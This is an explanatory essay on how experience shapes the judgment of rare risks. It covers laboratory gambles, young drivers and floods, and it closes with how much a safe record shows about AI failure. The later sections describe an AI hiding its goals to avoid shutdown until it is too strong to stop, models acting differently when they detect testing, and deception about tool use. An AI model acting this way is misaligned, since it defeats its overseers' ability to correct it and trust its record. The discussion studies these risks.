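The similarity account implies that people's reaction to a rare event should rise and fall over time, and researchers have found this pattern, which they call the wavy recency effect. Erev and Marx show it in data from 128 people who chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times with full feedback. Three rounds after the gamble produced its rare outcome, good or bad, people were least likely to choose the button that the outcome favoured. They were most likely to choose it after 11 to 16 rounds. People were therefore least likely to avoid the gamble about 3 rounds after a rare loss, when the loss was still fresh.

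Horowitz and Plonsky found the same low point in their new data, exactly 3 rounds after the loss. They say people acted as if the rare event became more likely the longer it went without happening. When Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev analysed published data in 2015, the wave was larger than matching sequences alone would produce, so in their final model people also sometimes follow trends.

People also tend to switch options after any surprise, even when that means moving to a gamble that just lost. In Horowitz and Plonsky's data, participants who had just played safe moved to the gamble 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, and 48% of the time after seeing it gain 1. Those who had just gambled also switched more often after the loss, 33% of the time compared with 22%. Neither greater fear of the gamble nor a habit of choosing whichever option did better last time can explain both increases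 in switching.

The average share of risky choices would not have shown these reactions. Horowitz and Plonsky gave the same gamble to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the earlier results. Like the human participants, both models neglected the rare loss on average. But they avoided the gamble in the round right after a loss and mostly returned to it in the next, with no wave, which is roughly the pattern the memory explanation predicts for people.

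Nobody knows how the timing of the wave would apply outside the laboratory. Each round lasted a few seconds, and participants lost points that counted towards a bonus of 50 pence. The results still suggest that even people who have just suffered a rare loss may not stay cautious for long when they keep seeing how the risky option turns out.

### When a bad outcome ends the sampling

People in those experiments saw what the gamble paid even when they avoided it. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), Plonsky and Erev found the wave after rare losses only when people had this information. They attribute the difference partly to the hot-stove effect, the tendency to abandon an option after a bad outcome.

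Denrell and March (2001) introduced the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, suggesting that people and organisations may avoid risk because of how they gather information, rather than because of their character or culture, as is commonly thought. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and find out the truth, but those who underrate it stop choosing it and so keep their mistaken view. Denrell later extended the argument in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to people who choose the option less often without giving it up.

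An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A gamble gains 1 with a probability of 95% and loses 10 otherwise, so it earns 0.45 per round on average and is worth playing. A person plays until their own average falls below zero, then quits for good. Anyone who loses in the first 10 rounds will quit, because at most 9 gains can't make up for a loss of 10, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Those who quit behave as if they greatly overweight a 5% risk, but their decision is reasonable given the only information they have.

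Researchers have observed in experiments that people take fewer risks as they gain experience. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* attributes this decline to more people having met a loss at some point as the rounds go on. It also describes a natural remedy, in which friends, employers and colleagues push people into activities they would otherwise avoid, which gives them a chance to discover that a bad first impression was wrong.

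In a 2016 study, Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin traced the careers of company managers. Those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later ran their companies with less debt and less investment. Hertwig and Wulff cite similar evidence that people who lived through events such as the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards.

Missing feedback can't fully explain this caution. An investor who has left the stock market can still read share prices in the newspaper, which is close to full feedback, and a manager can watch rivals borrow and prosper. People may remember extreme losses more strongly than other outcomes, and some laboratory experiments support this. They may also have learned something true about how badly an economy can fail. Managers weren't assigned to bankrupt firms at random, so cautious companies may also have been more willing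 to hire managers who had worked at one.

Caution can also outlast the people who learned it, but not by much. Hertwig and Wulff describe research on 1,300 settlements that had experienced major floods. People moved to safer ground after a flood but began moving back towards the river in the second generation.

### Young drivers after a collision

Most people can't give up an activity they need every day. In *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?*, O'Brien, Bible and colleagues (2017) studied this question with 254 drivers aged 16 and 17. They fitted the drivers' cars with cameras and accelerometers, which record sudden changes of speed and direction, and counted how often each driver started rapidly, braked hard or turned sharply per 1,000 miles. Because they counted per mile, driving less would not by itself make someone look more careful.

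Forty-one of the drivers had a severe collision during the study. Their rate of abrupt manoeuvres fell significantly in the first month after the collision, stayed at the lower level in the second and rose significantly in the third. Drivers without a collision showed no such changes at comparable times. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash* reports that the initial drop was about 34% and that the rate remained below its pre-collision level after the rise.

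Hertwig and Wulff attribute the rise to safe driving after the collision. They argue that each uneventful trip makes the collision a smaller part of the driver's experience, so the driver becomes less cautious. The data are consistent with this, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it against other explanations. Parents may have imposed rules after the collision and relaxed them later, or the drivers may have recovered from a shock that had little to do with estimating risk.

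The initial drop is also open to doubt. The drivers who went on to crash had been driving more riskily than the others, and some may have crashed during an unusually reckless period that would have ended anyway. Comparing them with drivers who didn't crash can't rule this out. O'Brien called for replication with other data. The sample of 41 collisions is also too small to show whether worse crashes produce longer caution.

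### What decides between neglect and caution

Whether people neglect or avoid a rare harm depends first on whether they have experienced it. Those who have not, who are the majority at every sample size in the table's middle column, tend to act as if it will not happen. Hertwig and Wulff argue that caution among those who have is more likely to fade if they can't avoid the activity or if they can see the outcomes of what they avoided.

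The young drivers had to keep driving, and their caution began to fade within three months. Participants with full feedback could avoid the gamble but still saw its results, and they resumed gambling within a few rounds. Participants with partial feedback who stopped choosing the gamble received no further evidence about it, so their caution could last indefinitely. Hertwig and Wulff add that the reaction depends on whether the person can take precautions and on what they think caused the harm. Someone who can turn off the stove has no need to avoid it, and someone who believes that lightning never strikes twice may feel safer after being hit.

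The evidence on these conditions comes mostly from small stakes and from risks of 5% or 10%, so applying them to catastrophes is an extrapolation. A family that leaves a flood plain can still hear about later floods, so the laboratory results suggest that its caution would fade. But when a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each occasion, hardly anyone has a loss to react to, so these conditions seldom apply.

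## Whether experience lowers the estimated risk or only its influence on choices

Someone who takes no precautions after years without a disaster may believe that the risk is tiny, or may believe that it is sizeable but act as if it were tiny. Their behaviour looks the same either way, so researchers have to measure beliefs as well as choices.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, separated three ways a rare event can lose influence. Sampling error is the difference between the event's true probability and its frequency in the sample a person saw. Judgement error is the difference between that frequency and the probability the person estimates when asked. Probability weighting is the difference between that estimate and the weight the event gets in the person's choice.

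Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of a loss. Someone tries it 20 times and sees one loss. They tell a researcher that the chance is about 8%, but then choose as if it were 4%. Sampling error explains the drop from 10% to 5%, judgement error explains the rise to 8%, and weighting explains the drop to 4%. A correct statistic would fix the sampling and judgement errors, but it would not help someone who already knows the right number and disregards it.

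### The argument for sampling error

Fox and Hadar obtained the raw data from the 2004 experiment and tested whether prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's weights, predicted each student's choices. The theory was wrong about most choices when Fox and Hadar used the true probabilities, which the students did not know. It predicted most choices correctly when they used the frequencies each student had seen, about as often as it did for choices from description.

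People can appear to underweight a rare outcome because they never saw it. In one choice, the first button gives a 2.5% chance of 32 and the second gives a 25% chance of 3, and both otherwise give zero. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second, so they will think they are choosing between nothing and a chance of 3. They will take the chance of 3, and an experimenter who knows about the 32 will record that they underweighted it.

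The reanalysis could not show what the students believed, so Fox and Hadar ran the experiment again with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates tracked the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of 6 percentage points. Prospect theory was contradicted by 60% of choices when Fox and Hadar applied it to the true probabilities, but it agreed with 63% when they used the students' own estimates. They concluded that undersampling accounts for almost all of the apparent underweighting, and that it was too early to call for a separate theory of decisions from experience.

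The evidence for undersampling is strong, but the evidence that people overweight what they have seen is weaker. The students' choices matched the theory 63% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Because of the amplification effect, many of the students would also have picked the same option whether they treated a 10% risk as 10% or as 17%.

### What remains when the sample is accurate

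Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) found that the gap narrowed but did not close as people made more draws. The share of samples without the rare event fell from 50% to 25% with higher stakes and to 10% with 100 draws. This suggests that sampling error is not the whole explanation, because if it were, people with accurate samples would choose like people who read descriptions.

Hau and colleagues also asked the participants with larger samples to estimate the frequencies they had seen. The estimates were off by an average of 8.5 points in the higher-stakes study and 6.6 points in the 100-draw study, and people slightly overestimated small probabilities. Overestimating rare events should have given them more influence on choices, yet participants chose the option that the rare event favoured only 46% and 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who read descriptions. The same 110 readers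 served as the comparison group for all three studies, so anything unusual about them would have affected every gap.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error. They first asked each of 121 students in Boston a series of questions to find the sum, X, that made a 90% chance of X as attractive as a 10% chance of $40. Some of the students then read a description of the two gambles and chose between them, with X reduced by 2 cents. Others had to draw every ball from two on-screen boxes of 100 balls each before choosing. They could keep a tally, and most did. Each student also did a version with an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of $20.

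Across both versions, 56% of the readers took the long shot, compared with 38% of those who had drawn all the balls. Barron and Ursino conclude that sampling error is enough to produce apparent underweighting but is not necessary for it. They concede that every student's X came from described gambles, so only the students who drew balls had to change format between the two stages, which could have affected their choices.

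Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed six problems from the 2003 experiment with repeated choices. They kept only the participants, roughly half, who had seen the rare event about as often as its probability implied. In four problems, the choices did not change significantly. In the other two, more people chose the option with the better average, but most still chose the option that underweighting predicts.

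### Separating the causes within one experiment

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several explanations at once with 198 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of cards in two colours, one for each payoff. Some participants read the share of each colour as a percentage, and the rest learned it from the cards in one of four ways:

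- They turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards while choosing.
- They did the same without the record, so they had to rely on memory.
- They had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck.
- They saw only 18 cards, a number that could not reproduce the true odds.

Cubitt and colleagues used six gambles with a rare outcome and counted how often people made the choice that overweighting that outcome predicts. People who read descriptions of the gambles made that choice 9.35 percentage points more often than all those who had learned about them by turning over cards. This gap is close to the average of 9.7 points in the 2018 meta-analysis. Of the possible causes of the gap that were tested separately, only sampling error made a statistically significant difference, and only when the rare colour had turned up less often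 than its true probability implied.

That result does not rule out other causes. The difference between the readers and the people without a record was not significant, but it was slightly larger than the average in the meta-analysis. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights from all the participants' choices. People who had seen the whole deck still gave rare events more weight than their probability, as did people who read the odds. Those without a record gave a 2.5% chance of a prize significantly less weight than people who read the odds. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that undersampling is the main cause of the gap and that memory, or people's doubts about their memory, may have a smaller effect. None of their gambles involved losing money, so a rare bad outcome only meant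 missing a prize.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, also point out that a sample of any size leaves some doubt about the true odds, even if its frequencies happen to match them, whereas a stated probability leaves nothing to infer.

In one example, a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. She has seen five similar launches, one of which succeeded. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above 16.7%, because 0.167 × 12 is about 2. If she knew that the chance was exactly 20%, launching would be better on average. With only five launches as evidence, and no prior reason to favour any probability, there is a 26% chance that the true figure is below 16.7%. Keeping the old product may therefore be a reasonable response to limited evidence, even though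 it looks like underweighting a 20% chance.

Klingebiel and Zhu compared three groups to separate this doubt from the effect of experience, in one experiment with 214 students and another with 299 people recruited online. One group drew its own samples, the second saw a record of someone else's draws, and the third read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible, and the people who drew samples could see a record of their draws. The main analysis left out samples that had fewer than five draws or did not include the rare event.

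About a third of the gap was between people who read probabilities and people who saw records of sampled draws. The other two-thirds was between people who saw those records and people who drew the samples themselves. The table gives the parameter g that Klingebiel and Zhu fitted for each group and the weight it implies for a 10% chance.

| What people received | Fitted g | Weight of a 10% chance |
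|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.78 | 15% |
| A record of someone else's draws | 0.94 | 11% |
| Their own draws | 1.22 | 6% |

The estimates are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. People who drew samples had odds of making the choice that underweighting predicts that were 1.58 times those of people who read probabilities. Their odds were 1.36 times those of people who saw records, but this ratio could plausibly be 1, so the effect of drawing the outcomes oneself remains uncertain.

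Klingebiel and Zhu argue that the underweighting need not be a bias. People who relied on samples responded more strongly to the statistical evidence and more often chose the option with the better expected payoff than people who read probabilities did.

The studies with accurate samples generally find that rare events get less weight after experience than after description, though the difference is small or uncertain in some of them. Their results differ on whether that weight falls below the true probability. Cubitt and colleagues find that it stays above, Hau and colleagues find that it is about right, and Klingebiel and Zhu estimate that it falls below, though their interval for g just includes 1.

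The answer may also depend on how extreme the outcome is. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme. Catastrophes are both rare and extreme, but even the extreme outcomes in laboratory experiments are small sums of money.

When nobody in a community has experienced a disaster, its observed frequency is zero, so sampling error is as large as it can be. Prospect theory gives zero weight to an event with zero probability, so even Fox and Hadar's account implies that people who rely only on their own experience will ignore the risk completely. This is an extrapolation from gambles, and it does not apply to people who have also heard a warning.

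### The same gambles given to language models

A language model can read the odds of a gamble or a list of its past outcomes without drawing any of them itself, so it can be used to test whether format alone changes choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models the same choices in both forms, with histories of 20 or 100 outcomes, and asked 360 people in the United States to make the same choices, all built from three pairs of gambles. They measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an imaginary agent who always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

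Among the leading commercial models, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as the imaginary agent would, and changed only moderately when they received histories of outcomes. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the agent less well and moved much further from it when given histories. Among open-weight models, even the reasoning models mostly changed a great deal. Many models chose better with 100 outcomes than with 20, so the length of the text probably did not cause the change.

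The results show that presenting a gamble as a list of outcomes can change the choices of a system that has not lived through any of them. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of format completely, because the list and the stated odds did not carry exactly the same information. Ge and colleagues illustrate a 70% chance of $100 with a history in which $100 appears in 15 of 20 rounds, or 75%. A history also leaves the true odds uncertain, as Klingebiel and Zhu's records did.

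The study provides little evidence about human psychology. No leading commercial model's pattern of choices had a correlation above 0.42 with the human pattern. Seeing histories also moved people's choices closer to those of the imaginary agent, while it moved the models' choices further away. A model receives the whole list at once, so it does not decide when to stop sampling, wait between outcomes or lose money along the way. The human participants read lists too, so even their results test format more than experience.

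### Overestimating a risk while acting as if it were small

Fox and Hadar's students estimated probabilities accurately after free sampling. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, studied repeated choices with full feedback and found that people overestimated the probability of rare events but gave those events too little weight in their choices.

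In their first experiment, 24 Technion students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, so both options had the same average loss. Every student saw the same sequence of outcomes, in which the gamble lost in 15 rounds. After each choice in rounds 51 to 100, the students estimated the chance that the gamble would lose in the next round.

The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%, although the gamble had lost in only about 16% of the rounds so far. If the chance were 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 per round on average, nearly twice the sure loss. The students still chose it 80% of the time in those rounds.

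The sequence of outcomes may have encouraged them, because the gamble lost ten times in the first 50 rounds and only five times in the last 50. In the second half it therefore lost an average of 2 per round and was the better option. This does not explain the high estimates, and the same pattern appeared in two later experiments with 400 rounds and newly drawn random outcomes. In those experiments, one randomly chosen round determined each student's payment. The table covers the second half of each experiment, when the students also gave estimates. The true probability of the rare outcome was 15% throughout.

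| Students | Sure option | Gamble | Average estimate for the rare outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Lose 3 | 15% chance of losing 20, otherwise 0 | 27% | 80% |
| 40 | Lose 1.3, or gain 2.7 in a second version | 15% chance of losing 3, otherwise lose 1 (4 points added to each payoff in the second version) | 22% | 81% |
| 20 | Gain 2.7 | 15% chance of gaining 18, otherwise 0 | 21% | 23% |

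In the last row, where the rare outcome was a large win, students overestimated its probability and still seldom took the gamble, so the pattern does not depend on a fear of losses.

The averages could show this pattern if some people overestimated the risk and others underweighted it, so Barron and Yechiam checked each student. In the first experiment, 15 of the 24 students gave estimates that conflicted with their choices, and all 15 overestimated the chance of the loss while mostly gambling. So did 20 of the 40 students in the second experiment. In the third, all 20 overestimated the chance of the rare win but chose as if they underweighted it. Barron and Ursino's 2013 paper reports the 24-student experiment again with identical figures, so it should not count as a replication.

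The students who estimated a higher chance of loss gambled less. In the second experiment, the correlation between the average estimate and the share of risky choices was −0.48.

### Why estimates and choices diverge

Barron and Yechiam attribute the choices to reliance on small samples and the estimates partly to random error. An estimate of a 15% risk can be too low by at most 15 points but too high by as much as 85, so careless answers raise the average. If four in five people answered 15% and the fifth picked a number between 0 and 100 at random, the average would be 22%, the same as in the 40-student experiment. Careless answers cannot be the only cause, because 25 of those 40 students gave average estimates above 15%. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) also argue that the opposite reactions to rare events come from two distinct sources of error and do not contradict each other.

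Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found that people's choices were consistent with their beliefs, but that the beliefs were often wrong. Most participants thought they could find and exploit patterns in the outcomes, although there were none.

An invented example shows how this could produce the first experiment's results. Suppose that in one round out of five, a student thinks a loss is due, estimates its chance at 95% and plays safe. In the other four, the student estimates the chance at 10% and gambles. The average estimate is 27% and the student gambles 80% of the time, as in the experiment, yet every choice fits the student's belief at that moment.

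In Barron and Yechiam's data, students also changed their estimates from round to round. Right after a loss, they put the chance of another at 18%, compared with 28% after a round without one. They seem to have assumed that a loss had become less likely because one had just happened, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Even so, they were more cautious after a loss. Over all 100 rounds, they chose the gamble 56% of the time right after a loss and 77% of the time after a round without one.

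### When surveys and precautions disagree

Barron and Yechiam looked for the same reaction to a real danger. Between September 2000 and August 2002, suicide bombings occurred in Israel on 71 of 700 days. In the summer of 2002, 85 Technion students answered questions about that period on a scale from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more than usual). Barron and Yechiam randomly assigned 43 students to rate how cautious they were about another attack, and 42 to rate how likely one was.

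| Previous day | Caution | Chance of another attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Attack with deaths | 3.56 | 2.21 |

The students reported more caution after a fatal attack, but thought another attack less likely. Caution seems to have been the better response, since attacks on record were almost twice as likely on the day after another attack as on other days, although this difference was only marginally significant. The study measured caution only by what people remembered. People may also be more careful after an attack because they are upset or because everyone around them is careful, without having estimated any risk.

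Surveys of how likely people think a disaster is can therefore give the opposite impression from records of the precautions they take. If residents near a volcano put the chance of an eruption at 20% but hardly any of them buy insurance, they seem alarmed in the survey but complacent in the insurance records. Changes over time can mislead in the same way, because people who lower their estimate of the risk after a disaster may not have become less careful.

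Differences between people's answers may be more informative than the average answer. Students who gave higher estimates gambled less, and respondents to the climate survey who gave a disaster a higher probability more often reported avoiding a flight. A survey can therefore help identify who is more concerned, even when the average is a poor guide to how many people will act.

The average estimate of a risk becomes less reliable as the risk gets smaller. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, and one person in five answered at random while the rest answered correctly, the average estimate would be about 10%, but the median would still be 1 in 10,000. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was 0.04%.

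Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation*, tested two possible remedies for people's tendency to overestimate how often a rare event occurs while giving it too little weight in repeated choices. People still made both errors when they could read an accurate description of the event's frequency. Rewarding accurate estimates reduced the discrepancy. Researchers cannot easily offer that reward for a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no observed frequency to compare the estimates with.

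## What a long safe record shows

Laboratory researchers can compare people's choices with the true odds because they set those odds themselves. Nobody knows the true odds of an unprecedented catastrophe, so people who worry less as safe years accumulate may be making a mistake or may be learning from evidence. That depends on how likely they would have been to see the same safe record if the danger were real. They should lower their estimate a lot if a real danger would probably have become apparent by now, but hardly at all if it would probably have stayed hidden. In the second case, a large fall in judged probability is a bias.

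### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

Nearly 800,000 people live in the red zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession to illustrate how such experience might affect beliefs. If an event has happened on s of n occasions, the rule puts the chance of it happening on the next at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has lived there for 20 years has seen about 7,300 safe days, so the rule puts the chance that tomorrow will be safe at 7,301/7,302, or more than 99.9%.

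By the same reasoning, the chance that the next m days will all be safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which for another 20 years is 7,301/14,601, or 50%. Residents' experience therefore justifies feeling sure about tomorrow, but not equally sure about the next two decades. Even if they count every safe day since 1944, the chance of an eruption in the next 20 years is about 20%.

These figures are not forecasts for Vesuvius. Hertwig and Wulff call the example simplistic. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every daily chance of an eruption from 0% to 100% was equally likely, and it leaves out everything volcanologists know about the mountain.

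Doctors often use a calculation that gives an upper limit instead of a single estimate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand had explained it in 1983 in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

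If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing none in n independent occasions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A complication rate above about 3% would therefore produce 100 clean operations in a row less than 5% of the time, so a surgeon with that record can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The actual rate may be well below 3%, or even zero.

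Someone who has had 10,000 uneventful interactions with an AI system, which takes nearly three years at ten a day, can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. By that method, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures over a billion interactions. To rule out a rate above one failure per billion, a tester would need about 3 billion safe interactions.

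The estimated failure rate also depends on the method. After 10,000 safe interactions, Laplace's rule gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 failures per billion interactions. Jeffreys smoothing, a common alternative, adds half a failure to the record instead of a whole one and gives about 50,000 per billion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions in this way, and recommends using whatever is already known about the risk.

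The rule can make people too worried as well as too calm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's pessimism compounds when someone combines several risks by adding their upper limits. Suppose that none of ten kinds of failure has occurred in 10,000 interactions. The ten limits add up to 30 in 10,000, but the limit on all ten kinds together is still 3 in 10,000, because no failure of any kind has occurred.

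### Updating the chance that a system has a defect

With a new technology, people often want to know whether it has a dangerous defect at all. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has one. Bayes' rule shows how far a run of safe interactions should lower that figure. If s is the chance that a defective system would get through the whole run without a failure, and a sound system always would, the new probability of a defect is:

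0.1 × s / (0.1 × s + 0.9)

If the defect appears in 1 interaction in 1,000, the chance that it stays hidden for 1,000 interactions is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The probability of a defect then falls from 10% to 0.037/0.937, or about 4%. If the defect appears in 1 interaction in a million, the chance that it stays hidden is 99.9%, and the probability of a defect stays at almost exactly 10%. The last row of the table is for someone who does not know how often the defect would appear and considers the three rates in the rows above equally likely.

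| How often the defect shows itself | After 1,000 safe interactions | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.0005% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Only in conditions not yet met | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown | 8.1% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

For the person in the last row, the estimate should never fall below about 3.6%, however long the safe run continues, because ordinary use can't reveal a defect that it doesn't trigger. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 8% after a thousand interactions would be sound, but concluding that the danger was imaginary would not.

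The table also shows why personal experience is a poor guide to rare defects even when people interpret it perfectly. A thousand interactions is a lot for one user, but a developer may have records of millions. A user who learns that a million other people have had no failures has much better evidence than their own history, as long as they would have heard about any failure.

All of this concerns what a person should believe, and people's choices may not follow their estimates, as Barron and Yechiam found.

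### Where the inference fails

The calculations assume that the system stays the same, that interactions are independent, and that the harm could have occurred in the interactions that turned out to be safe. These assumptions often fail for AI systems.

Developers regularly replace their models, so a user's safe record may come mostly from models that are no longer in use. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in which the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next, so past tests provide no information about future ones. Models usually change less than that, but a new version with new abilities or access to new tools may fail in ways that its predecessor could not.

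A risk can also grow without any visible change in the activity. Hertwig and Wulff use lung cancer as an example. The first years of smoking are uneventful for nearly all smokers, which may explain why young smokers see little danger in each cigarette. The risk of dying then rises steeply with age, especially for those who continue to smoke.

If failures share a cause, a million interactions are not a million independent tests. For example, thousands of companies might run copies of one model that malfunctions when a widely used program changes its file format. Every interaction before the change would be safe, and then many would fail at once. For this defect, the whole safe record would count as one test, done with the old file format.

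A user who checks a system's arithmetic learns how often it makes arithmetic mistakes, but little about whether it would help someone build a weapon or delete a company's data, because these are different kinds of failure. Ordinary users, unlike attackers, also rarely try to make a system fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a deliberate or accidental shift in the kind of input a model receives can make catastrophic failures much more common.

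The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more troubling possibility, which he called a treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, because they would correct it or shut it down if it behaved badly. It would act on its real goals only once it was too strong for them to stop. Until then it would behave as well as a safe system, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. In the calculation above, s would be 100% and the 10% would never fall.

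Bostrom's argument depends on how well the system hides its goals. If a system understood its situation but revealed them once in 10,000 interactions, a long record would be informative. A system may also be too limited to plan such a deception, in which case its good behaviour is some evidence of its present goals but little evidence of a more capable successor's. The argument therefore shows that observers who see only good behaviour cannot rule out deception, not that current systems are deceptive.

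A weaker version of the problem already affects testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, reports that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. A good test record may therefore not describe how a model behaves in use, even if the model has no hidden plan.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to observe them

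Nobody could look back and find that humanity had already become extinct, so some researchers conclude that a long history without extinction provides little or no evidence that extinction is unlikely. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that the historical record leads people to underestimate such risks, and called the set of unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar point in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long isn't enough to reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

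Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and some eruptions can kill everyone. Jill lives on Mars, safe from the eruptions, and has studied Earth's history. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But both know the same facts about the eruptions so far, so Thomas concludes that they should estimate the same risk.

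Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Survivors would expect to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times higher. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides.

Suppose Jack looks back on 11 periods and finds one eruption, which was not fatal. He considers whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

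| Evidence | Which chance it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 times |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 times |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 times |

The evidence as a whole strongly favours the observed frequency, because survival was much less likely under the more dangerous hypothesis. The middle row does favour that hypothesis, and those who worry about the anthropic shadow rely on it, but they take survival for granted and so ignore the most informative fact.

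Thomas gives the same reply to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who in 2019 estimated the rate of natural human extinction from our species' 200,000 years of survival. That record supports an annual risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. They worried that the estimate might be biased, because humans may have needed a long time before they could study their own past. Thomas shows that in their model this requirement multiplies the support for every possible rate by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change.

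Thomas assumes that people should set their confidence in an event equal to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will exist. Some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world imply otherwise, and he expects the assumption to be controversial. His case is persuasive for hazards with a long and stable history, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

Whether Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference for AI, because the record is so short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have used such systems on a large scale for about four years. If the annual risk of an extinction-level disaster were constant, four safe years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above 53%.

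### The case for gradual deployment

A record of real use still provides evidence that is hard to get any other way. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should expect gradual change. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), they think AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, at a pace limited by institutions and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

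This directly answers fears of sudden disaster, since small failures would appear first and people could correct them. Its weak point, which Bostrom identified, is that a system might do well in minor roles for reasons that stop applying in major ones. The answer also depends on slow adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Narayanan and Kapoor on how past technologies took decades to transform economies, but also gives the counterargument that advanced AI might solve its own deployment problems and spread much faster. *Grounded Scaling* itself disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress will be smooth, and predicts that agents' success will improve sharply past a certain threshold.

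OpenAI's study offers evidence for the developers' side of the argument. Williams and colleagues claim that past conversations can help evaluators "forecast how language models will behave in the real world". They took users' conversations with one model, removed the last reply from each, and had the next model write a new one. Automated graders then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same graders on real conversations to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

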